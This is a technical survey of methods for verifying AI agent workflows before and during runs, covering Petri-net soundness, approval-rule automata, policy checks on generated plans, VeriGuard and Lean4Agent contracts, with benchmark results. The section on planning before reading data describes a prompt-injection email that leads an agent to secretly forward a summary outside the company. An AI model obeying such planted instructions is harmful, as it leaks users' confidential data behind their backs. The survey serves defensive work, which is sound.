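Researchers began checking office workflows this way in the 1990s. Van der Aalst, in *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management*, argued for describing them as Petri nets. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which here represent tasks. A task can run when each of its input places holds a token. Running it removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place.

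A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place *i* and one end place *o*, in which every place and task lies on a path from *i* to *o*. A new case, such as an incoming email, begins as one token in *i*. Let a marking *M* record how many tokens each place holds, and let *R*(*M*) be all the markings that can follow from *M*. Write [*i*] for the marking with a single token in *i*, and [*o*] for the one with a single token in *o*. The net is sound if it meets three conditions, which *Deciding Reachability and the Covering Problem with Diagnostics* (2026) states in nearly this form:

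$$\forall M \in R([i]):\ [o] \in R(M)$$

$$\forall M \in R([i]):\ o \in M \Rightarrow M = [o]$$

$$\forall t\ \ \exists M \in R([i]):\ t \text{ can run in } M$$

The first condition means that a case can still finish, whatever has happened so far. The second means that no work is left over when the case finishes. The third means that every task *t* can run in at least one case.

Suppose the company wants both a manager and a lawyer to approve replies to complaints. If the workflow sends each draft to only one of them but `send` waits for both approvals, the case gets stuck, which breaks the first condition. If the draft goes to both people but `send` runs after each approval, the customer gets two emails, which breaks the second condition.

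Agentproof's checks would miss both faults because they follow one path at a time, and each path in these graphs looks complete. Tracking tokens can detect the faults, because tokens show when a step has to wait and when work is left over.

Mistakes like these are common. In *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 business process models that found errors in at least 10 percent. For 604 models published by the software company SAP, a simple method found obvious flaws in 5.6 percent, and a more precise one found errors in 20.9 percent. Many of the errors arose where one type of split met a different type of join, as in the two-approver example.

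Soundness can be much harder to check than reachability. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022) proved in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* that checking soundness is EXPSPACE-complete in general, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the net. But many workflows are free-choice nets, in which any two tasks that compete for a token need the same input tokens. Checking these takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the net. Agentproof could probably add a check for waiting steps that runs in reasonable time if it accepted only free-choice nets.

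If a workflow allows cancellation, one task can remove all the tokens from other places, for example when a customer withdraws a request. No procedure can decide soundness for every net of this kind. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) extended this result to the last standard version of soundness for which the answer was unknown.

### Turning an approval rule into an automaton

Checking a rule about the order of steps requires some memory of what has already happened. An automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur, provides that memory.

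Agentproof attaches events to nodes, and a human node produces the same event whether the person says yes or no. To tell the two answers apart, suppose the company adds a tool step, `record_yes`, on the "yes" edge between `approve` and `send`. The rule "no sending before human approval" then becomes an automaton with three states:

| Current state | After `record_yes` | After `send` | After any other step |
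|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | violated | waiting |
| approved | approved | approved | approved |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The checker searches pairs, each made up of a node and the automaton's state after that node has run. A search over nodes alone isn't enough, because a run can reach `send` both with and without approval. Here is the search on the version with the forgotten edge from `draft` to `send`:

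```
take from the list       add to the list
(start, waiting)         (classify, waiting)
(classify, waiting)      (end, waiting), (draft, waiting)
(end, waiting)           nothing
(draft, waiting)         (approve, waiting), (send, violated)
```

The last pair breaks the rule. Each pair keeps a note of the pair that led to it, so the checker can trace the route back and print the witness path:

```
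start --> classify --> draft --> send
```

If the developer deletes the forgotten edge, the search continues past `draft` without finding a violation:

```
take from the list       add to the list
(draft, waiting)         (approve, waiting)
(approve, waiting)       (record_yes, approved)
(record_yes, approved)   (send, approved)
(send, approved)         (end, approved)
(end, approved)          nothing
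```

The "no" edge from `approve` leads back to (draft, waiting), which the search has already visited, so the loop adds no work. With 7 nodes in the graph and 3 states in the automaton, there are 21 possible pairs, and the search visits only 8. For a fixed automaton, the work still grows linearly with the size of the graph.

The automaton also catches a fault that the deletion check misses. Suppose someone connects the third "no" to `send` instead of `end`, so that the customer receives a draft the reviewer has rejected three times. Every path to `send` still passes through a human node, so the deletion check finds nothing. The automaton is in the "waiting" state when the run reaches `send`, so it reports a violation.

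The automaton could also catch the `polish` fault if it had one more column, in which `polish` changes the state from "approved" back to "waiting". The workflow would then need a new approval after the wording changes. Someone would have to add the same state change for every other step that can alter the text.

Agentproof normally builds its automata from a policy language with seven forms. One form forbids a tool, and another, written `a -> F b`, requires *b* to follow *a*. No form expresses "not *a* until *b*", so the company would have to build the automaton above by hand or use the deletion check.

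One of the published example policies, "Deploy approval", shows how easily a rule can go wrong. It reads `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which requires approval after the deployment. In the printed automaton, a violation occurs only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval would pass. The software may be stricter, since the evaluation reports a violation for a missing review after an email draft.

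Another example, `tool:draft -> F tool:review -> F tool:send`, orders the steps sensibly but would reject the email workflow's loop. The rule requires a review and then a send before the next draft, but in the loop a refused draft leads straight to another draft.

### Paths that no run can take

The search assumes that a run can follow any edge, including combinations of branches that never occur together. Suppose the company replies only to complaints but logs every email:

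```
classify --complaint--> draft --> approve --> log
classify --thank-you------------------------> log
log --complaint--> send
log --thank-you--> end
```

The graph contains the path `classify`, `log`, `send`, which skips approval. No email can take it, because an email with the label "thank-you" at the first branch has the same label at the second. Agentproof would still report a violation. The developer could avoid this false alarm by moving `send` to the complaint branch, before `log`.

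Parallel steps can cause false alarms too. Suppose `approve` and `attach_invoice` run at the same time and `send` waits for both. The path through `attach_invoice` contains no human node, but the email can't go out until the person has approved it. The researchers have not measured how often false alarms happen on real workflows. They suggest including branch conditions in the search to rule out impossible paths.

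Impossible paths have the opposite effect on checks that require a path to exist, because they can hide a fault. Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026), in *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, describe a workflow for resolving disputes between Wikipedia editors. A ban stops an editor from writing on any page, including the page for appeals. A path to the appeal step exists, but banned editors can't use it. Similarly, Agentproof's exit checks can't prove that a workflow will finish. The email workflow would still pass them without its limit of three drafts, even though a reviewer who rejected every draft would keep it running forever.

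### Results on 18 workflows

The researchers tested *Agentproof* on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. They reported structural defects in 5 of them (27 percent). The defects were two dead ends, an exit that no run could reach, a router with the wrong type of edge and a tool node with no named tools. The unreachable exit was in a brainstorming workflow whose agents took turns forever.

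The paper also reports that 10 of the 18 workflows (55 percent) broke a rule requiring a human step, though not all of them needed one. The researchers give this check a precision of 0.75 with one false alarm, which implies that only three workflows clearly lacked a human step they needed. They considered the other six arguable.

The researchers deliberately included common mistakes, so neither percentage estimates how often deployed workflows are faulty. Even if the 18 workflows had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for structural defects would run from about 10 to 53 percent. The results also can't be applied to machine-generated workflows, since a language model may make different mistakes. Measuring the defect rate in those workflows would require running the checker on a large set of generated graphs. The SAP figures are better evidence of how often people make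 such errors, because nobody wrote those models to test a checker.

The team also wrote 15 policies and compared the graph search with ten random simulated runs of each workflow. The search found every violation of the two main kinds that appeared in the simulated runs, plus one that did not. All 15 policies fitted the seven forms, but the same team designed the policy language.

On artificial graphs, the structural checks took 4 milliseconds for 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds for 5,000, or 26 times as long for five times as many nodes. The researchers attribute this faster-than-linear growth to two checks that repeatedly scan the full list of edges, which a better implementation could avoid. The delay is negligible for workflows with a dozen nodes.

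Agentproof converted every node and edge from the four toolkits correctly in 27 test cases, apart from recognising human steps in LangGraph. These cases used simplified stand-ins for the toolkits' own objects. Even if they had been a random sample of real workflows, 27 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for Agentproof's fast fault detection as "very low", partly because it comes from one study of 18 workflows.

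### Plans generated at run time

Dantas and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that static analysis works only on finite graphs specified in advance, so it can't check plans that an agent generates in response to what it observes. For such agents, they recommend checks during the run.

The objection applies fully only when an agent chooses one step at a time. Once a model has finished writing a workflow for a query, the workflow's graph is as complete as any template's. Agentproof's structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds on a 50-node graph, so they would add almost no delay. The generator would have to produce a graph or use one of the four toolkits, because Agentproof can't directly analyse arbitrary Python programs.

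A system that edits its graph mid-run needs a new check after each edit, and the check should start from the current node and the automaton's current state.

An agent that freely chooses every action also has a graph, but an uninformative one:

```
start --> model --> end
model <--> search
model <--> ask_person
model <--> send
```

The search immediately finds the path `start`, `model`, `send`. The alarm is correct, since nothing in the graph stops the model from sending an unapproved email. But a careful agent and a careless one with the same tools have the same graph, so the check gives the same result for both.

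The automaton is still useful for such an agent, because Agentproof can also run it as a monitor on live events. If the agent tries to call `send` while the state is "waiting", the monitor can block the call. Agentproof's monitors processed 1,000 events in about 4 milliseconds. The approval event has to come from the reviewer's own software, because an agent that could call `record_yes` could approve its own email.

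Dantas and colleagues suggest two ways to extend static checks to plans that change. The first is to build the graph as the agent works and check each addition, which amounts to a run-time check if the agent reveals only its next action. The second is to verify templates in advance and then confirm that each new plan fits one of them, which suits requests that share a common structure.

Van der Aalst made a similar distinction in the 1990s. His definition of workflow included ad hoc processes, where someone defines or adapts the procedure for each case. It excluded collaborative processes, such as people working together by exchanging messages, where making the procedure explicit is impossible or unnecessary.

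### What agent platforms check today

In June 2026, Flandre and colleagues reviewed what ten agent platforms check before deployment. They looked for checks on data formats and connections, on agent behaviour, and on coordination between agents, such as finding an agent that no path reaches.

| Platform | Formats and connections | Behaviour | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Data types | None | Graph compilation |
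| CrewAI | Data types | None | Structure check |
| Vellum | Interfaces | Test suite | None |
| Rivet | Data types | Test suite | None |
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore | Tool interface descriptions | None | None |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | JSON format rules | None | None |
| Claude SDK, Google ADK, DSPy, AutoGen | None | None | None |

No platform covers all three areas. The two test suites have to run parts of the workflow, so they can miss a fault on a branch that no test uses. LangGraph's compilation step would not catch the forgotten edge from `draft` to `send`, because it has no approval policy to check and the edge would not leave any node orphaned.

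According to the review's text, DSPy and Google's agent builder have partial checks of interfaces or tools, but the review's table lists none for DSPy or Google's ADK. The review also reports that every platform except AutoGen has its own checks during the run. AutoGen mainly relies on a person's approval or a sandbox when it executes generated code.

In *Diagnosing Workflow Processes using Woflan*, Verbeek, Basten and van der Aalst complained that the business workflow products of their day also lacked support for verification, so design errors led to costly failures during runs.

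Flandre and colleagues also built their own checker, with twelve rules about how agents work together. One requires strong actions, such as banning a user, to pass through a single decision point. Another requires the workflow to combine separate reports about the same event before it changes a user's record, so that one bad post doesn't count twice. A third requires the appeal step to stay reachable after a ban, which would catch the Wikipedia fault.

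The researchers tested the checker on 48 versions of three workflows, half of them with deliberate errors, and it found every error without a false alarm. It also gave the expected results on 168 versions that had the same logic but a different structure, such as one agent's job split between two. Since the researchers wrote both the rules and the errors, the perfect score shows only that the software applies the rules correctly. They say that measuring how many real design faults the rules cover will require a larger collection of failed workflows.

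## Plans written as programs and checked against a policy

Agentproof checks the order of a workflow's steps but not the data that passes between them. It can confirm that a person approves every email, but not that the email leaves out the company's contracts. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* proposes a check that also covers the data. The model writes its whole plan as a small program, with named placeholders for results that don't exist yet. A checker then tests the program against formal rules, and the program can call tools only if it passes.

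### Writing the plan before reading any data

The main target is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent that can fetch and send mail to summarise an inbox. One message claims that legal compliance requires an outside backup, and tells the agent to send a summary to another address without mentioning it. The agent does so, and the user sees an ordinary summary.

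The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Meijer compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field. The standard defence against SQL injection is to keep commands separate from values. Similarly, the model here writes the plan from the request alone, with steps to fetch the emails, summarise them and return the summary. When the malicious message arrives, the plan is already complete and contains no step that sends anything. The summarising step may still use a model that the message can manipulate, but that model can only produce text.

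Planning first doesn't help if the model reads a malicious instruction before it writes the plan. An instruction to send copies of all emails elsewhere could be in a tool's description or in the user's request. The model might then write the leak into the plan, so the plan needs to be checked.

The article contains no experiment. Meijer expects planning in code to make agents more reliable, but acknowledges that the effect lacks a formal measurement.

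### Following a confidential file through a plan

Suppose an employee writes, "Send Ben in legal a summary of the Lima contract, and send Ana at Lima the delivery dates." The company's contracts are confidential, and Ana works for another firm. The model writes this plan:

```json
[
  {"call": "read_file", "path": "contracts/lima.txt", "result": "contract"},
  {"call": "summarise", "text": "@contract", "result": "summary"},
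  {"call": "send_email", "to": "ben@ourfirm.example", "body": "@summary"},
  {"call": "send_email", "to": "ana@lima.example", "body": "@summary"}
]
```

The names that begin with `@` are placeholders. The company's policy defines a source, where confidential data enters, and a sink, where it must not arrive:

```json
{
  "source": {"call": "read_file", "path": "contracts/*"},
  "sink": {"call": "send_email", "argument": "body",
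           "to": "any address outside ourfirm.example"}
}
```

The checker marks the result of every source as confidential. It then marks everything computed from a marked value, and looks for marked values at a sink:

```
contract       confidential    comes from contracts/
summary        confidential    computed from contract
email to Ben   accepted        confidential, but the address is inside
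email to Ana   rejected        confidential, and the address is outside
```

The witness path runs from `contract` through `summary` to the second email. Meijer suggests finding such paths with CodeQL or Semgrep, which programmers already use to look for security holes in ordinary code. With the path as feedback, the model could repair the plan:

```json
[
  {"call": "read_file", "path": "contracts/lima.txt", "result": "contract"},
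  {"call": "summarise", "text": "@contract", "result": "summary"},
  {"call": "read_file", "path": "public/delivery-dates.txt", "result": "dates"},
  {"call": "send_email", "to": "ben@ourfirm.example", "body": "@summary"},
  {"call": "send_email", "to": "ana@lima.example", "body": "@dates"}
]
```

This version passes, even though it emails an outsider after reading a confidential file. A rule based only on the order of steps would have to forbid that, because it doesn't distinguish between the two texts.

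The marking is so cautious that it would stop a summary containing only the words "contract signed". To allow such messages, the company could add a step that removes the mark once a person approves the exact text.

Simple marking can also miss a leak. Suppose the plan emails Ana the word "yes" if the contract contains a penalty clause, and sends nothing otherwise. Ana learns something about the contract even though the word "yes" is not computed from it. To catch this, the checker must also mark every action inside a branch that depends on a confidential value.

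### What a constraint solver adds

Marks show where a value can go, but not how large it is or which conditions it meets. Suppose the policy requires a person's approval for refunds over $100, and the model writes this plan:

```python
order = get_order(order_id)
if order.price <= 100:
    refund(order.price + order.shipping)
else:
    ask_person(order)
```

Nobody knows the price when the checker runs. A constraint solver such as Z3, which Meijer recommends, can treat the price *p* and the shipping cost *s* as unknowns. It searches for values that would lead to the refund and also break the rule:

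$$p \le 100, \qquad s \ge 0, \qquad p + s > 100$$

One solution is *p* = 100 and *s* = 1, a refund of $101 that nobody approved. If the model changes the plan to test the sum, the solver has to find values that make *p* + *s* both at most 100 and more than 100. None exist, so the rule holds for every possible order. In a later talk, *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes writing business rules as Horn clauses, statements of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one", and giving them to a solver.

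A solver can also rule out paths that no run can take, such as the one that caused a false alarm in the earlier workflow that logs every email.

Another of Meijer's examples concerns a user who asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The agent's plan deletes `*.txt`, which means every text file in the folder. If the task's postcondition is only that the two files are gone, the plan is correct. The specification also needs a frame condition, which limits what else may change:

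$$\forall f \notin \{\text{foo.txt}, \text{bar.txt}\}:\quad f \in \text{After} \Leftrightarrow f \in \text{Before}$$

Meijer gives the `delete_file` tool a frame condition, which states that files outside the pattern stay unchanged, and concludes that the plan now fails. That condition alone doesn't make the plan fail, because deleting `*.txt` still removes both files, which is all the task's printed postcondition requires. For the plan to fail, the task needs its own frame condition, as in the formula above. Without the tool's frame condition, though, the checker couldn't prove that a correct plan leaves the other files alone.

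### What the checker can't know yet

If the plan looks up Ana's address in a database, the checker can't tell whether the address is inside the company. But if the plan tests the address and sends the email only if the test succeeds, the checker can prove that branch safe for any address. *Soteria* uses such conditions, called guards, throughout its plans and checks every branch with a program verifier, Dafny. One of its rules requires the amount of an airline refund to come from a lookup of the same reservation. The proofs assume that tools behave as described, so *Soteria* stops the run if a tool's result doesn't match the tool's description.

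As in a graph check, the checker must allow for every branch or tool that a model could choose during the run.

The checker can trace confidential data through a loop of unknown length. A plan has a limited number of variables, so the checker can analyse the loop repeatedly until no new variable gets a mark. Limits on totals are harder to check. Suppose a plan refunds all of a customer's faulty orders, and the policy limits the total to $500. The number of orders is unknown before the plan runs, but the plan can keep a running total *t* and pay each refund *a* only if *t* + *a* ≤ 500. The checker then proves an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, which here is *t* ≤ 500. It is true at the start, when *t* is 0, and the test keeps it true after each refund, so the total stays within the limit for any number of orders.

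Some requests can't be fully planned in advance. If the employee writes, "Do whatever the attached checklist requires," the steps depend on a document that the model hasn't read. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a generated program call an agent that writes another program during the run. Both programs are in Haskell, whose types can limit what a program may do, and the inner program gets the same limits as the outer one. Neither may run until it passes the type checker. The guarantee covers the whole system only if the code that manages the agent, including its retries, is in the same language.

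Theodoros Tsampouris, Eleftherios Ioannidis and Andreas Symeonidis presented Pact, a language for agent workflows, in June at a workshop of the programming-language conference PLDI 2026. In Pact, a tool call can produce a description of later data, a workflow to run as a subroutine, or a policy for later steps. Pact also checks each of these against the surrounding program as soon as the model generates it, a process called "gradual validation". For example, a model might open an attachment and describe it as an invoice with a number and a date. If a later step refunds `invoice.amount`, a check at that point can find that the amount field is missing before any money moves.

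Pact can then try to recover, which its designers call self-healing. They report that this cut the model's output to nearly a third and halved the running time compared with programs that rely on assertions. These figures don't measure how many unsafe plans the checks stop.

If a deferred check fails, the steps before it have already run. For example, if the plan has emailed a customer that a refund is coming and the check then finds no refund amount, the email can't be unsent. A safer plan would run irreversible steps only after all the deferred checks have passed.

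*Soteria* provides the fullest test of planning and checking before the first tool call, with a monitor to check the rest during the run. On airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88 percent without breaking a rule, compared with 56 percent for the best alternative. On Toolathlon, a set of long tasks involving files and documents, it completed only 18.6 percent. The same model without guards completed 30.2 percent, but only 11.6 percent without breaking a rule. Soteria had no violations on any of the 207 tasks with any of four models, which is almost guaranteed because its monitor blocks any call that breaks a formal rule.

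### VeriGuard: proving the guard correct

Many agents never write a complete plan. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, handle these by proving properties of the program that guards the agent. The preparation happens offline:

1. A language model turns a written request, such as "contracts must not leave the company", into a Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes the conditions that the function must satisfy.
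2. Another model call looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading.
3. The system generates tests and revises the function until it passes.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions for all inputs. If it fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt.

For the contract rule, the result might look like this:

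```python
def policy(arguments):
    outside = not arguments["to"].endswith("@ourfirm.example")
    if arguments["has_contract_text"] and outside:
        return False, "Contract text may not leave the company."
    return True, "Allowed."
```

Nagini could prove that this function denies every email whose inputs show both contract text and an outside address, but the proof wouldn't show that the inputs are correct. Before each action, a language model reads the agent's records and fills in `to` and `has_contract_text`. If it misses a paragraph copied from a contract, the function allows the email despite the proof. The records can also contain text that an attacker wrote, so a prompt injection could target this model as well.

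The largest experiment used Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through their instructions, their tools' results, their memory and their planning. The table gives percentages averaged over these four kinds of attack. The averages are calculated from the paper's individual results, and four of those for completed tasks are higher than the paper's own averages, one by only 0.1 points. The guardrail is a language model that gets the same information as VeriGuard and judges each action directly.

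| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 42.1 | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 | 89.0 | 68.4 | 85.1 |

VeriGuard and the guardrail both reduced successful attacks to zero, so that result doesn't distinguish them. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard, perhaps mainly because of how it intervenes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 38.1 percent of tasks when VeriGuard blocked the whole action. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised this to 62.1 percent, but 11.9 percent of attacks succeeded. Also blocking the suspicious tool call raised completion to 63.3 percent, and no attacks succeeded. Without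 any attack, the same agents completed only 61.7 percent, so the chance to plan again may improve task completion as well as security.

Miculicich and colleagues also added VeriGuard's components one at a time. The first generated policy cut successful attacks from 53.5 percent to about 10 percent, and further refinement eliminated the rest before they added the formal proof, so the benchmark can't measure what the proof adds. The proof could still matter for rare combinations of inputs that none of these attacks produced.

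VeriGuard made every decision correctly on EICU-AC, which tests rules about who may see which hospital records. On Mind2Web-SC, which tests rules for using websites, it was right 95.1 to 97.2 percent of the time, depending on the model, and its mistakes were mostly refusals of permitted actions. AGrail, which keeps a memory of earlier safety checks, was right 98.4 percent of the time on Mind2Web-SC.

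### Translating a plan for a model checker

Meijer's checker reads the same program that the computer will run. If a plan exists only in ordinary language, someone has to translate it before a checker can read it. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can do this translation, using a collection of planning problems called PlanBench. The study considered only whether each plan was valid.

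The model turns each plan into a Kripke structure, a set of states with the permitted moves between them. Every fact becomes a variable that is true or false, and a separate variable records which action comes next. The model also writes the goal in linear temporal logic, where *F*(goal) means that the goal holds at some point in the run. A standard program called NuSMV then checks whether the plan reaches the goal. A refund step might look like this:

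```
next(refunded) := case
    stage = s1 & order_found : TRUE;
    TRUE                     : refunded;
esac;

LTLSPEC F refunded
```

At stage `s1`, `refunded` becomes true if the order exists and otherwise keeps its old value. If the translation leaves out `& order_found`, NuSMV will report that a plan to refund a non-existent order reaches its goal, which is true of the translated model but not of the plan.

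| Model and method | No usable translation | Correct, of the rest | Correct, of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | none | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | none | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Ramani and colleagues leave out unusable translations when they calculate accuracy. In the last column, these translations count as failures, because a company would have no verdict on those plans. With both models, translating the plan and checking it formally was less accurate than asking the model whether the plan was valid. With GPT-5, it also took three times as long.

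GPT-5's errors mostly caused valid plans to be rejected. Of the plans NuSMV approved, 99.4 percent were valid, but it approved only 93.3 percent of the valid plans that had a usable translation. Ramani and colleagues also found translations that passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. A translation has the advantage over a bare yes or no that a person can inspect it, but only someone who reads NuSMV's language would notice a missing condition. Stronger models should translate more accurately, though they may also get better at judging plans without a translation.

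### Where the rules come from

A plan can be proved to satisfy a rule and still be harmful if the rule is wrong. In Meijer's article, for example, the printed rule gives its source as `fetch_email`, but the workflow calls `fetch_mail`. The mismatch is harmless in an article, but a checker that matched names exactly would find no source in that workflow and would allow the emails to be sent anywhere. A company can catch such errors by testing each rule on a plan that should fail.

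For *Soteria*, writing and checking the general policies took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers compared them with the written policy clause by clause. They still found wrong and missing rules later, while auditing the results.

Unlike a general policy, the goal of a request is new each time, and only the user knows it. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, therefore designed a formal language that users without programming experience are meant to be able to read. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing servers. One of its formal queries reads:

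```
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
```

The remote is the server, and the controller is the machine that manages it. The query specifies the direction of the copy, whereas "copy the file from here to there" is ambiguous. The user confirms the query, and Astrogator checks whether a generated program does what it describes. The query leaves out technical details that a user might confirm without understanding. For example, it can contain the name "numpy", and an expert-maintained database supplies the package's exact name on each operating system.

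Councilman and colleagues had six language models write 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, then ran the programs on test machines to see which worked. Of these, 334 were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones, so 80 percent of the programs it accepted were correct, compared with 27 percent of all programs. Most of the correct programs it rejected used a valid alternative that the database didn't list, such as another path to the same software.

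Of the 70 incorrect programs that passed, 49 came from a single task, copying a file from one place to another on the server. These programs typically copied the file from the controller instead, which gives the right result only if the controller has an identical file. Astrogator reports assumptions like this so that the user can reject them, but no user reviewed them in the experiment. Another seven programs did more than the query described. Some overwrote a file they should have created only if it was missing, and others always restarted a server they should have restarted only if necessary. A frame condition would have excluded these, as with the deleted text files.

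Councilman and colleagues wrote all 21 queries by hand. In the full system they envisage, a language model would write the query, and the user would have to notice any mistake. They expect models to be able to write queries when given a few examples, but they did not test this, or whether users would notice a query that copies files in the wrong direction.

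## Lean4Agent: proving that each step receives what it needs

A plan can obey every policy and still fail because a step never gets the information it depends on. Suppose the `draft` step is told to quote "the refund terms found earlier", but no earlier step passes those terms on. The model then has to guess them. *Lean4Agent*, a system from June 2026, looks for such gaps before a workflow runs. It describes the workflow in Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs. A small trusted program checks each proof.

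Lean4Agent has three layers:

1. The structure check covers the graph, much like Agentproof's basic checks, and also confirms that an earlier step or an input supplies each variable a step reads.
2. The contract check gives each step preconditions and postconditions, and confirms that earlier steps should establish every precondition.
3. The trace check examines what happened in a run and looks for the step that broke its contract.

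The researchers note that current models rarely make structural mistakes, so the contracts are the most interesting part. A language model writes them from each step's instructions, using a library of predicates, which are yes-or-no properties such as "this text is not empty". A predicate can describe a variable, the information available to a step, or the whole graph. For example, a predicate about the graph can require a workflow to test a fix before submitting it.

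The contract check begins with a list of facts about the workflow's inputs. At each step, it looks for the preconditions on the list and then adds the step's postconditions. One of the published examples has these two steps:

```
find_evidence    writes  evidence_pack: snippets (text, source)
compose_answer   reads   evidence_pack: passages (quote, page), summary
```

The contract check rejects the workflow because no step produces the fields that `compose_answer` reads. A basic graph check would miss this problem because the variable `evidence_pack` exists and the steps are connected.

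### Evidence that an isolated step never passed on

The main example is a workflow for fixing a reported software bug. It has five steps, and these are the main contracts for a passing workflow with the same five stages:

| Step | Needs | Should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | The bug report | Notes on the code |
| Reproduce | Notes on the code | Evidence of the bug |
| Fix | Notes on the code, evidence of the bug | Evidence of the fix |
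| Verify | Evidence of the bug, evidence of the fix | Evidence that the fix works |
| Submit | Evidence of the fix | The finished patch |

Every item in the middle column is an input or appears in the last column of an earlier row. But this is enough to give each step what it needs only if the step can see what earlier steps produced. The workflow format has two kinds of model step. A `step` continues the earlier conversation, while a `task` starts a new one. The passing workflow uses `step` throughout, and the failing one uses `task`.

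In the failing workflow, the "fix" instruction repeats the bug report and then continues, "Now that you've reproduced the issue and understand the root cause". The model receiving it has done neither, because the reproduction happened in a separate conversation and the workflow saves none of it to a variable. The "verify" step then needs the details of a fix that another isolated step made, and Lean4Agent reports this evidence as missing.

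The model can still recover some of the missing information, because the test script and the edited code remain on the computer, where a later step can search for them. The reasoning behind the edit is gone. With GPT-5.2, the workflow that failed the check still solved 52 percent of the test problems. A failed check therefore means the workflow relies on information it doesn't pass on, which makes success less likely but not impossible.

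### How little a contract may require

Most of the evidence in this example has a very weak contract. The "verify" step has five postconditions, but four are labels that the trace check doesn't test. The fifth is only that the evidence is non-empty text, so "I could not run the tests" would satisfy it. Lean can prove that such text should be available to the next step, but not that it is true or useful.

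A contract can also go out of date during a run, as when the `polish` step rewords an approved email. In the printed Lean file, the code that lists the facts after each step only adds facts and never removes them. If the checker works the same way and `polish` overwrites the draft, the old approval stays on the list and `send` passes. `send` would fail the check if `polish` saved its text under a new name and `send` required approval of that text. A safer rule would remove every fact about a variable when a step overwrites it.

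### "Can succeed" and "will succeed"

Lean can't prove anything about what a language model will write, so the contract check needs an assumption, which the researchers call LLMExec:

$$\forall s_i,\ \forall \Pi:\quad \Pi \models \text{pre}_i \ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, \Pi' = \text{LLM}(s_i, \Pi)\ \text{ such that }\ \Pi' \models \text{post}_i$$

Here Π is the set of facts before step *s*ᵢ, Π′ is the set of facts after it, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The assumption is that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce an output that meets its postconditions. This would be true even of a step that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

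Suppose a workflow has ten steps, each of which can succeed and does so 95 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The workflow passes the contract check but fails two times in five. For the whole workflow to succeed 95 percent of the time, each of its ten steps would need to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time.

Failures at different steps are often not independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives bounds on the chance that every step succeeds, and these hold however the failures are related. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is between 50 and 95 percent. The paper also reports 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the trials in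 which either failed.

Such overlap helps a chain of steps that must all succeed. If two steps each fail 5 percent of the time with the same 90 percent overlap, both succeed 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.3 percent if their failures are independent. But overlap harms a workflow in which one step is supposed to catch another's mistakes, because both fail 4.7 percent of the time instead of 0.25 percent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap.

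Bhardwaj and colleagues use contracts that specify a minimum probability that a step will succeed, not just that it can. Someone has to measure that probability by running the step, so the contract no longer depends on a static check alone. *Soteria* avoids some of this difficulty by attaching contracts to tools instead of model steps, since ordinary software usually behaves more consistently.

The Lean version of LLMExec is also too broad, because it applies to any step someone could define, including one whose postcondition is impossible. From such a step, Lean could derive a contradiction and then prove any statement. The printed verdicts don't depend on this assumption, because Lean reaches them by running a function that compares preconditions with established facts. The flaw would matter if someone used LLMExec to prove a stronger theorem about a workflow.

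A program can enforce some contracts instead of assuming them. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels of assurance. A "prompt-only" rule appears in the model's instructions, and nothing checks it. A program tests a "code-checked" rule, for example by comparing the refund amount in a draft with the order record. The step has no means of breaking a "capability-bound" rule. For example, a `draft` step without access to the mail server can't send an email, whatever the model writes.

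### Do workflows that pass the check work better?

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 40 candidate workflows and their contracts. For each of two benchmarks, they picked three workflows at random from those that passed the contract check and three from those that failed. Five other models then ran all six.

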